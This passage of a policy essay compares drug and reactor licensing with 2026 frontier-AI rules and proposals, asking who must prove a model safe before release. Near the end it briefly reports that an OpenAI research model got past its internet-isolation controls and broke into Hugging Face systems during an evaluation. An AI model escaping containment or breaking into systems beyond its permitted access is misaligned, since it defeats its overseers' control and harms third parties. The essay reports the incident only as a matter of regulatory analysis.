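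Regulators seem to hurry even without an official deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that the United States approves about twice as many drugs in December as in an average month, and other countries in their sample approve nearly three times as many. Approvals also rise before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in Asia. Drugs approved in these rushes had more reports of serious harm, even after the researchers controlled for the disease and the drug's novelty.

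Cohen and colleagues put the toll at 1,400 to 9,000 lives a year. The estimate is rough because people report side effects unevenly, and report more of them for popular drugs. The researchers also couldn't measure how many patients benefited from getting the drugs sooner. If regulators are usually too strict, a hasty December review could do more good than harm.

Better monitoring of drugs after they go on sale could in principle make faster approval safer. In 2007, Congress gave the FDA stronger powers to order studies and label changes, but a review of 560 drugs found that these powers made no significant difference to how soon the agency first took safety action on a drug, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*.

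### How strict should approval be?

A regulator can approve a useless drug or refuse one that works. Let *q* be the share of drugs in trials that work, *A* the harm from approving a useless drug, and *R* the harm from refusing a good one. If a useless drug passes with probability *α* and a good one fails with probability *β*, the expected harm per drug is

(1 − *q*) × *A* × *α* + *q* × *R* × *β*

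A lower bar raises *α* and reduces *β*. The best bar minimizes the total. The table shows the best bar if half of all drugs work and the trial would detect a working drug 90% of the time at the usual 2.5% threshold.

| Relative harm | Best threshold (*α*) | Good drugs refused (*β*) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusal 10 times as bad | 18% | 1% |
| Equally bad | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong approval 3 times as bad | 2.5% | 10% |
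| Wrong approval 10 times as bad | 1% | 18% |

Under these assumptions, a regulator using the 2.5% threshold treats a wrong approval as three times as bad as a wrong refusal. If only a tenth of drugs worked, the same threshold would imply that a wrong refusal is three times as bad as a wrong approval. We therefore can't tell from the threshold alone whether the FDA is too strict.

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) makes a fuller calculation for 25 of the deadliest diseases, using data on the death and disability each one causes. For pancreatic cancer, which had no effective treatment, the best threshold was 27.9%, more than ten times the usual one. For prostate cancer it was 1.2%, so the usual threshold was too lenient. A dying patient with no other options loses little by trying a drug that turns out to be useless, whereas someone with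 a milder disease has more to lose.

The idea of weighing the two errors is over 60 years old, but drug developers have only recently begun to use it, according to the review *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024). One reason for caution is that companies would respond to a lower bar. Suppose a trial costs $50 million and approval would bring in $1 billion. At a threshold of 27.9%, a company with a useless drug could expect

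0.279 × $1 billion = $279 million

from running the trial, so it would gamble. At 2.5% it could expect only $25 million and would lose money on average. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) warns that once the threshold exceeds the cost of the trial divided by the revenue (here 5%), useless drugs could make up nearly all of those approved. It recommends a quarter of that ratio, or 1.25% in this example.

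A regulator that lowered its approval standard for pancreatic cancer drugs could therefore attract so many applications for bad drugs that the lower standard was no longer justified. It could try to prevent this by making companies pay for larger trials, or by limiting what they earn until they have better evidence.

### Why reactors became expensive

The evidence on reactors is harder to interpret, because each plant is a huge construction project and many things besides regulation can raise its cost. In a 2016 study, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus collected the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. American costs fell at first, then rose from $600–$900 per kilowatt to about $1,800–$2,500, in 2010 dollars, for reactors started between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident. Reactors still under construction when the accident happened cost up to $11,000 per kilowatt.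 Regulators were changing the requirements during construction, and builders sometimes had to redo finished work.

South Korea's reactor construction costs fell over several decades, although its reactors also need licences. But Koomey, Hultman and Grubler objected in 2017 that nobody had independently audited the Korean figures. They also criticised the study for using "overnight" costs, which leave out interest. At 8% a year, with even spending, interest adds about 22% to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build and 64% to one that takes twelve. Overnight costs therefore omit much of the cost of delay, including delays that regulators cause.

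Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) analyzed what drove the cost of building American nuclear plants. Indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision accounted for more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. At recent plants, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry expected.

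Regulation may explain more than a minority of the cost increase, because the categories overlap. A new safety rule can mean more drawings, more inspectors and more workers waiting for instructions, all of which look like poor management in the accounts. But the two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia still cost more than twice the original estimate of about $14 billion, even though their main safety questions were settled before construction. An unfinished design and inexperienced suppliers caused much of the overrun.

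### Deaths from burning coal instead

When a country doesn't build a reactor, it usually burns more fossil fuel, and the pollution kills people. Markandya and Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that European coal power caused about 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, gas 2.8 and nuclear 0.07. A one-gigawatt reactor running 90% of the time produces 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. At those rates, it would save about 190 lives a year by replacing coal or about 20 by replacing gas.

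The world has had roughly one large reactor melt per 4,000 reactor-years. For meltdowns to cancel out the lives saved by replacing coal, each would have to kill about

190 × 4,000 = 760,000 people

For gas, the figure is about 80,000. Even high estimates of the eventual deaths from Chernobyl are mostly in the tens of thousands. The comparison leaves out the cost of evacuation and cleanup, which was enormous at Fukushima, and modern coal plants with good filters kill fewer people. Still, the comparison suggests that blocking a reactor is usually more dangerous than allowing it where the alternative is coal.

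Kharecha and Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971. That figure measures the benefit of reactors that were built. The number of deaths caused by strict licensing is much harder to estimate, because American utilities cancelled many reactors in the 1970s and 1980s when electricity demand grew more slowly than expected and interest rates rose. Lang's 2017 estimate that up to 9.5 million people died because nuclear power stopped growing at its early pace assumes that neither factor would have slowed that growth.

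A better-designed study looks at the Tennessee Valley Authority, which shut two nuclear plants in 1985 over safety concerns. Severnini (2017) found that coal plants replaced almost all of the lost electricity, and that average birth weight fell by about 5% in the places where pollution rose most. Closing the reactors may still have been reasonable, because they did have safety problems.

### Victims nobody can name

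Nobody can identify the babies in Tennessee who would have been heavier if the reactors had kept running, and the people harmed by a drug's delay are also hard to identify. People harmed by a bad drug often know what harmed them, and they can sue or testify to Congress. But someone who dies waiting for a good drug usually dies of an ordinary disease, and the family may never learn that the drug existed. The economist Milton Friedman argued that this makes the FDA too cautious, because officials are blamed for bad approvals but almost never for bad refusals. President Kennedy gave Frances Kelsey a medal for keeping thalidomide off the market, but a reviewer would be unlikely to get one for approving a good drug six months early.

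The earlier table shows how large the effect could be. If a regulator thinks the two errors are equally bad but notices only a third of the people harmed by wrong refusals, it would choose a threshold of 2.5% instead of 5.3% and refuse 10% of good drugs instead of 5.3%.

But patients can make themselves visible. In October 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to drugs, and police arrested nearly 180 of them. The agency expanded early access to treatments for deadly diseases soon afterwards. Deadlines also press the agency to decide quickly because, as Carpenter and colleagues point out, anyone can see that it has missed one, while the damage from a rushed decision is uncertain and takes years to appear. The December rush also suggests that regulators sometimes lean towards approval. Cohen and colleagues think this is because people judge agencies by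 how many drugs they approve, and because companies and patient groups push for approval.

So Friedman identified a real bias, but its direction depends on which mistakes people outside the agency can see and who is organised enough to complain about them.

### What the tests are worth

Defenders of drug approval argue that compulsory trials produce knowledge that the market wouldn't. A company that pays for a good trial helps its competitors if the result applies to their drugs too, and it loses money if its own drug fails. Patients could pay an independent tester, but everyone could use the results for free once they were public. Doctors might also distrust tests that companies commissioned.

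Peltzman reasoned that if approval made new drugs more trustworthy, people would want more of them, and companies might introduce more despite the extra cost. Instead, companies introduced far fewer. Average sales per new drug did rise, from $1.7 million a year for drugs introduced in 1957–61 to $3.2 million for those introduced in 1967–71, but new drugs' share of the market fell from 20% to 5.5%. Any gain in trust was too small to offset the sales lost because fewer drugs were introduced.

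But sales are a poor measure of what doctors learn from trials. In the 1980s, many doctors gave encainide and flecainide to people who had survived heart attacks, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats that often preceded sudden death. A government-funded trial then compared the drugs with a placebo. After about ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of 743 on the placebo. Doctors hadn't noticed the extra deaths because heart patients often die even without the drugs.

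The FDA had approved both drugs, based largely on their effect on heartbeats, so approval is only as reliable as the evidence the regulator demands. But the problem hadn't come to light in the market either, and a drug that kills one patient in 20 could have stayed popular for years. *Peltzman Revisited* argues the opposite, citing the Covid-19 vaccines of 2020, whose accelerated approval brought enormous net benefits. Those vaccines still went through trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. The speed came mostly from running steps in parallel and starting production early, which governments could pay for without dropping the requirement for proof.

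### Separating the burden from everything else

Studies of the 1962 drug amendments can't show what happens when a government first makes companies prove safety, because American drug companies had been doing that since 1938. The amendments also made several changes at once, just after thalidomide. Comparing America with Britain can separate the effects of these changes from worldwide trends, but not from each other. The years between 1938 and 1962 produced antibiotics, the first antipsychotics and many other important drugs, so a requirement to prove safety is at least compatible with rapid innovation, though nobody knows whether there would have been more without it.

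American reactor builders have had to prove safety since 1954. Their costs have both fallen and risen under that rule, so the burden of proof alone can't explain the rise. But it did let regulators keep adding requirements, and changing them during construction was probably more expensive than setting strict ones at the start.

The benefits are even harder to measure because they may consist mostly of rare disasters that didn't happen. If a drug disaster on the scale of thalidomide would otherwise occur once every 50 years on average, there is an 85% chance that none would occur in an eight-year period like the one Peltzman studied after 1962. A study that short would almost certainly detect the drop in new drugs, but it would probably miss the prevention of disasters, which was the main reason for the law.

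## Who must prove what before a frontier model is released today, and who wants that changed?

As of December 2026, no law in force in the United States or the European Union requires developers to convince an official that a frontier model is safe before they release it. Developers do have a burden of production, which means they must describe how they handle severe risks, publish or submit assessments, and report serious incidents. But for several weeks in the summer of 2026, the US government decided when two companies could offer their newest models to the public, without publishing a standard that the models had to meet.

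### State laws on disclosure and audits

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time the model is released. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and regularly send the office a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

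The developer chooses its own risk thresholds and tests. If it breaks its own framework or misleads the public about a catastrophic risk, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but must prove that it happened. The law does not let the attorney general block a release on the grounds that the thresholds are too lax, so a developer with a weak framework complies as long as it follows that framework.

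New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 and allow only 72 hours to report an incident. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also prohibited releasing any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition. Even the original version would have put the burden of proof on the state, which would have had to prove the unreasonable risk in court.

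An Illinois law, SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. No state had required this before, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor can reveal that a developer isn't keeping its promises, but the developer doesn't need the auditor's approval to release a model.

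*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group ARI, objects that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. That is a fair description of the state laws, but less so of Europe's.

### The EU's duty to reduce risk

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the model from theft, report serious incidents, and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. These duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that breach them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

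The act requires developers to mitigate risks, not just describe how they handle them, so the Commission can object that a developer's precautions are too weak. But it doesn't approve models in advance. It can evaluate a model itself, demand better precautions if the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", and restrict a model or order its recall. If the evidence is inconclusive, the model stays on the market. Developers who have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks, but they decide for themselves whether those risks are acceptable.

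The developer has the burden of persuasion on one question. It may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, but the Commission rejects the argument if the developer hasn't substantiated it. If the developer loses, it must carry out the extra duties but can still sell the model.

The reporting duty may be weaker than it looks. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the act defines a serious incident only for AI *systems*, meaning models set up for a particular use, not for the models themselves. This leaves developers room to dispute what they must report.

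### An order that disclaimed licensing

The events leading to the US executive order on advanced AI began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, he reportedly did so because David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had raised concerns. He signed a scaled-back version on 2 June.

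Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. They may also work with the government to choose those partners. Because the partners get access before the public does, the public could wait longer than 30 days for the model.

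The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new AI models. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in its alert *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), nevertheless called the order the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. OpenAI promised that week to take part, according to Dent's *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (2026).

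*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, notes that a voluntary review misses the models of any developer that declines to join. It adds that the government might define covered models too narrowly and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The briefing also notes a continuing shift in federal policy from AI safety, which includes aligning models with human values, to AI security. A model that was poor at hacking would fall outside the order even if its developer strongly suspected it was misaligned.

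### Two models held back

On Friday 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the department had acted on national security grounds. The department relied on its power over exports. Under American law, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner already in the country can count as an export. To be sure of complying, Anthropic cut off every customer's access to both models.

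Anthropic suggested that the government had misunderstood some security flaws in Fable 5. The company also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law (Defensemirror.com, *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5*, 2026). On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

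On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* said that the government had asked it to start with a limited release, and that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given the model a "green light". Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reported that the public launch would follow on 9 July, 13 days after the preview.

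The executive order set a deadline of 1 August for the voluntary framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House met the deadline but would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

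Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for records on the US AI evaluation framework and received 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) thought the pages revealed the framework only "very partly". In early November, the Trump administration declined to hand over the key documents despite its September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

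### Is this an applicant burden?

The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing. It reasons that OpenAI could hardly treat a request to delay GPT-5.6 as optional after the government had forced Anthropic's models off the market. This seems right about the pressure on OpenAI. No law required the company to wait for the government's approval, but it had just seen the Commerce Department act against a rival.

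However, a company can need permission without having a burden of proof. Published rules set out roughly what drug makers and reactor builders must show, and these companies can challenge a refusal at a hearing and then in court.

The public knows almost nothing about who must prove what in the federal review of AI models. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that even the list of covered models and who may read the framework are unknown. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI had to show that GPT-5.6 was safe enough, whether officials had to find a specific danger, or whether they just wanted more time. Depending on which it was, the same inconclusive test result would lead to different decisions.

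The government could keep the exact hacking tasks in its tests secret and still publish who decides, by when, on what general standard, and how a developer can appeal. If developers knew the tasks, they could train their models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn something too. The NRC already withholds security-sensitive details about power plants while publishing the rules for getting a licence.

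Another possibility is that the developers know the standard. The order lets the government share its assessments with them "as appropriate". If officials have privately told OpenAI and Anthropic what they must show about a model, the companies may face something close to the burden of proof an applicant bears. Since we don't know whether that has happened, "official discretion" is a better description, because the government can hold a model back but nobody outside can tell which side has to prove anything.

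### The FRONTIER Act

The main alternative in the House of Representatives would write most of this into law. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including Trahan.

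The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would place more duties on larger developers. Every developer of a frontier model would have to publish a report on each new model by the time of its release. A developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue would also have to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor each year and register with the Commerce Department. A developer with more than $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue would also have to hire a private verifier licensed by the department.

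At least every six months, the verifier would assess whether the developer's precautions were adequate for models on sale and models used internally. The developer would have 14 days to respond to any recommended changes, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge the response. The department would receive a copy of this judgement.

Under the bill, a developer could release a new model before it had been assessed, and would not automatically have to withdraw it after a bad assessment. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, refusing it access or not filing the required reports, but none for failing the assessment. The department would write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, so it could later require developers to act on some bad assessments.

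Verifiers, unlike developers, would bear an applicant's burden of proof. To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, and the department would have to find every element of its assessment plan adequate. It would lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to carry too much risk, unless it could show that it had spotted the problem and that the developer had ignored its advice. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict, but the developer chooses and hires its verifier, and the bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

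### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

Verifiers would judge whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. *Catastrophic risk* here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model might do so by helping someone build a weapon, by committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Misalignment could cause either of the last two.

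This resembles the test for drugs more than the test for reactors, since a large benefit can justify a large risk. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that killed a million people. If the verifier valued each life at $10 million, the expected loss would be

1/1,000 × 1,000,000 × $10 million = $10 billion

The model would pass. If the chance were 1 in 100, the expected loss would be $100 billion and the model would fail. (The numbers are invented.) Nobody can currently measure such a probability to within a factor of ten, so the result would often depend on how the verifier handled uncertainty. The bill's wording, which asks for precautions "adequate to ensure" that benefits outweigh the risk, suggests that doubt should count against the developer. But the bill has no explicit rule for close cases, and the verifiers would write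 their own methods.

Under this calculation, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths is also acceptable if the economic benefit is large enough. But most of the people who would die might get little of that benefit, whereas a patient who takes a risky cancer drug might be cured by it.

### The emergency power

Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office states that the government would have the burden of persuasion, and the bill itself requires the Secretary to demonstrate at a hearing that "adequate evidence" supports the order.

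That may be less demanding than it sounds. The bill doesn't define adequate evidence, and it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Since a catastrophic risk is itself only a risk of disaster, on a literal reading the Secretary would only have to show that a material risk of mass death existed now, even if no deaths were imminent. A court might read "imminent" more strictly.

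The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, without the full written finding and, in an urgent case, without warning the developer. The order would last at most 45 days. A developer that asked for a hearing as soon as it received the order would get a decision within 30 days, and the order would lapse a week later unless the Secretary had replaced it with a final one. A final order would require the written finding and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on current facts. If the government couldn't prove its case in time, the developer could resume.

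The EPA took ten years to prepare its first asbestos ban, but it had to gather most of its own evidence. The verifier would already have access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, so 45 days may be more realistic than the EPA's experience suggests. The verifier would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act would give the government access to evidence but leave it with the burden of proof, much as the law did with Brian Schaffer's parents, who could see their school district's records. This access helps when the developer's files contain the evidence, but when a model is suspected of misalignment, the developer may not know whether it is misaligned either.

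The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could no longer use export controls for that purpose, though it might still try to justify them on other national security grounds. The bill would bar states from imposing their own rules on disclosure, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets.

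If Congress passed the bill, the assessments would take time to start, because the department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

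### Compulsory tests and an outright ban

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department and prohibit developers from deploying an advanced AI system unless they took part. Developers would have to hand over whatever was needed for the programme, possibly including the model's weights, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The tests would cover loss of control as well as misuse.

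The bill would require developers to put their models through the tests, but a developer whose model did badly could still release it, at least until Congress acted on the results. This is a pure burden of production, like the EU's "no data, no market" rule for chemicals. It would give the government much better evidence than it has now, and give the public a reason to ask why a developer was selling a model that had failed.

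Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to the magazine *Reason*, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Under a ban, a developer can't win approval by showing that its system is safe. The question is whether the system has a prohibited trait, which prosecutors in a criminal case would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt.

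| | What the developer supplies | Who must persuade | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Frameworks, model and incident reports, audits in Illinois | The state, that the developer broke one of these duties | Release |
| EU AI Act | Tests, precautions, incident reports | The Commission, before it restricts a model | Release |
| US federal review | Voluntary access to the model | Unknown | Release in law, delay in practice |
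| FRONTIER Act | Reports, audits, access for a verifier | The Commerce Secretary, to suspend a model | Release, possibly after a short suspension |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Whatever the tests require | Nobody | Release |

### Proposals for approval

None of these arrangements would make a developer prove that a model is safe before release, though people have been proposing such a requirement for a decade. In 2016 the lawyer Andrew Tutt argued in *An FDA for Algorithms* that some algorithms would soon be so complex that courts could not work out after an accident what had gone wrong or who was to blame. He proposed a specialist agency that would sort algorithms by how dangerous and how hard to understand they are, and keep the worst off the market until trials had shown that they were safe and effective.

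In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and take the licence away from companies that broke its safety standards. At the same hearing Gary Marcus asked for a safety review like the FDA's before developers released a system to roughly 100 million people. Altman's rule would depend on what a model could do and Marcus's on how many people would use it, so a small private release of a very dangerous model would need permission only under Altman's.

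In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies were more cautious. They wanted safety standards and compulsory reporting, and presented licensing as one possible means of enforcement. They also saw a problem with making the need for a licence depend on whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Such capabilities can appear unexpectedly, so a developer may not know that its model needs a licence until after the tests that licensing is supposed to require.

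In response, later proposals moved the decision earlier. *Safe Before Sale*, which the Ada Lovelace Institute in London published in December 2023, recommended several approval gates over a model's life, with the burden of proof on the developer at each. *Certified Safe*, a 2024 proposal for the largest AI projects, has two main gates, one before large-scale training and the other before deployment. A gate before training would also cover internal use, since a developer can't misuse or lose control of a model that it hasn't trained. But there would be no model to test at that stage, so the developer could offer only plans and evidence from earlier models.

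The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, gathered experts on drugs and AI for *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). The report gives a reason for wanting FDA-style approval of AI, though not a full design for it. The FDA gets good information from drug companies because it can keep their products off the market, while a regulator that can only ask for reports has less leverage.

| Proposal | Trigger | Evidence | Decision-maker |
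|---|---|---|---|
| Tutt (2016) | The most dangerous or opaque algorithms | Trials showing safety and effectiveness | New federal agency |
| Altman (2023) | Capability above a set scale | Compliance with safety standards, tests for dangerous abilities, outside audits | New licensing agency |
| Marcus (2023) | Release to very large numbers of people | Safety review before release, monitoring afterwards | Agency with power to recall |
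| Anderljung and colleagues (2023) | Potentially dangerous capabilities | Risk assessments and outside scrutiny | Government supervisor, perhaps with licensing powers |
| Ada Lovelace Institute (2023) | High-risk foundation models | Evidence at each gate, with outside audits | Independent regulator |
| AI Now (2024) | Left open | Evidence of both safety and benefit | Regulator able to block sale |
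| *Certified Safe* (2024) | The largest training projects | Plans before training, experiments before deployment | Regulator, at two gates |

The proposals cover who should decide in much more detail than how much evidence is enough. *Certified Safe* is unusual in acknowledging this gap, and lists the requirements for deployment and the reliability of experiments on models among its main unsolved problems. If an agency could veto a release but had no standard for the evidence, developers would be in roughly the same position as OpenAI in June 2026.

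Support for approval has continued in 2026. In an August paper, ARI called for the government to set mandatory standards, and for developers to test models and install adequate safeguards before releasing them to the public. In October, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, backed approval before release.

### The case against

The most common objection is that approval would slow American developers and help their competitors abroad. The June executive order opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and in July a White House adviser ruled out an "FDA for AI". Altman has also changed his mind, and told a Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval for powerful AI models would be "disastrous" for America's lead. The administration has been inconsistent about delay, since it ruled out an approval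 agency the same month it cleared GPT-5.6. Its position makes more sense as an objection to permanent rules, which would bind the government as well as the companies.

Delay also harms people, as it does with drugs. OpenAI complained that the government's process kept its best tools from users, developers and businesses. A model that can find software flaws helps people fix them as well as exploit them, so holding it back could leave systems vulnerable for longer. The executive order addresses this by letting selected partners use a model first. That works well for a large bank or power company that is selected, but it does little for anyone else.

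Others accept that frontier AI needs oversight but doubt that governments should examine it model by model. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models, as American law already does in finance and insurance, because any criterion for picking out risky models may soon be out of date. This is a serious problem for a threshold such as 10²⁶ operations, since a later model may do more with less computing. Regulating companies could still leave the burden of proof on the developer. A bank has to satisfy regulators before it opens, and a government could require the same of an AI developer without approving each model.

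*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and supervised by the government, do the checking. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. The private bodies could probably hire experts and update their tests faster than an agency. But developers could skip certification, and the protection would weaken lawsuits, which can expose dangers that regulators miss, as they did with General Motors' faulty ignition switches. ARI opposes any such immunity. It also argues that the government must do the checking at first because an independent market for it does not yet exist, and the FRONTIER Act would depend on that market.

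Critics of Altman's 2023 proposal suspected that licences would mainly protect OpenAI from smaller rivals. The history of drug regulation gives them some support, since innovation became more concentrated in large companies after the rules got stricter. Requiring approval only for the most expensive projects, as *Certified Safe* suggests, would spare most small developers. But it would not spare those trying to catch up with the leaders, and it would miss dangerous models that were cheap to build.

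## Which features would carry over to AI?

A government could borrow parts of drug and reactor licensing. AI companies have already built voluntary versions of several of these parts, many of them since an incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI research model got past the controls that kept it off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI had no plans to release that model, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it.

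### Refusal when evidence is missing

The FDA must refuse a drug if the tests don't show that it is safe, and the NRC turned down Oklo's reactor because of gaps in the application. An AI regulator with the same power could refuse a release without finding that the model was dangerous, if the developer had skipped an important test or couldn't explain a worrying result.

OpenAI already applies a rule like this to itself. Its *Preparedness Framework* bars it from deploying a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, so the company is both applicant and judge. The rule still has some force. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of *reinforcement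 learning*, or training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards. But a company can lift a voluntary pause when a rival gets ahead.

OpenAI seems to recognise this problem. On 30 November it proposed shared rules under which developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before they crossed each of a series of capability thresholds. This is close to putting the burden of proof on the applicant, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal does not specify where the first threshold lies or what evidence would be enough.

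A regulator that refuses incomplete applications has to publish a list of what a complete one contains. Oklo and the NRC disagreed for almost two years about what a complete application should contain. For AI, the list could start with material that leading developers already produce, such as results of tests for dangerous abilities, monitoring records and an account of each serious incident during training.

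### Tests the developer pays for and the regulator sees

A drug company pays for its own trials, but it can't report only the ones with favorable results. It can also get the FDA's written agreement to the design of a pivotal trial before the trial starts. The FDA can normally withdraw that agreement only if an important scientific problem emerges.

These protections matter even more for AI, because a developer can run many versions of a test cheaply. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing any one version, and the results are independent. If the developer runs ten versions and reports only the best, the chance of at least one pass is

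1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

OpenAI says outside groups have tested its models before release since GPT-4, often with their own methods. The company came closest to an agreed protocol with its gpt-oss models, when it asked outside experts to review its test methods before it published the weights. But OpenAI chose the experts and decided which advice to take.

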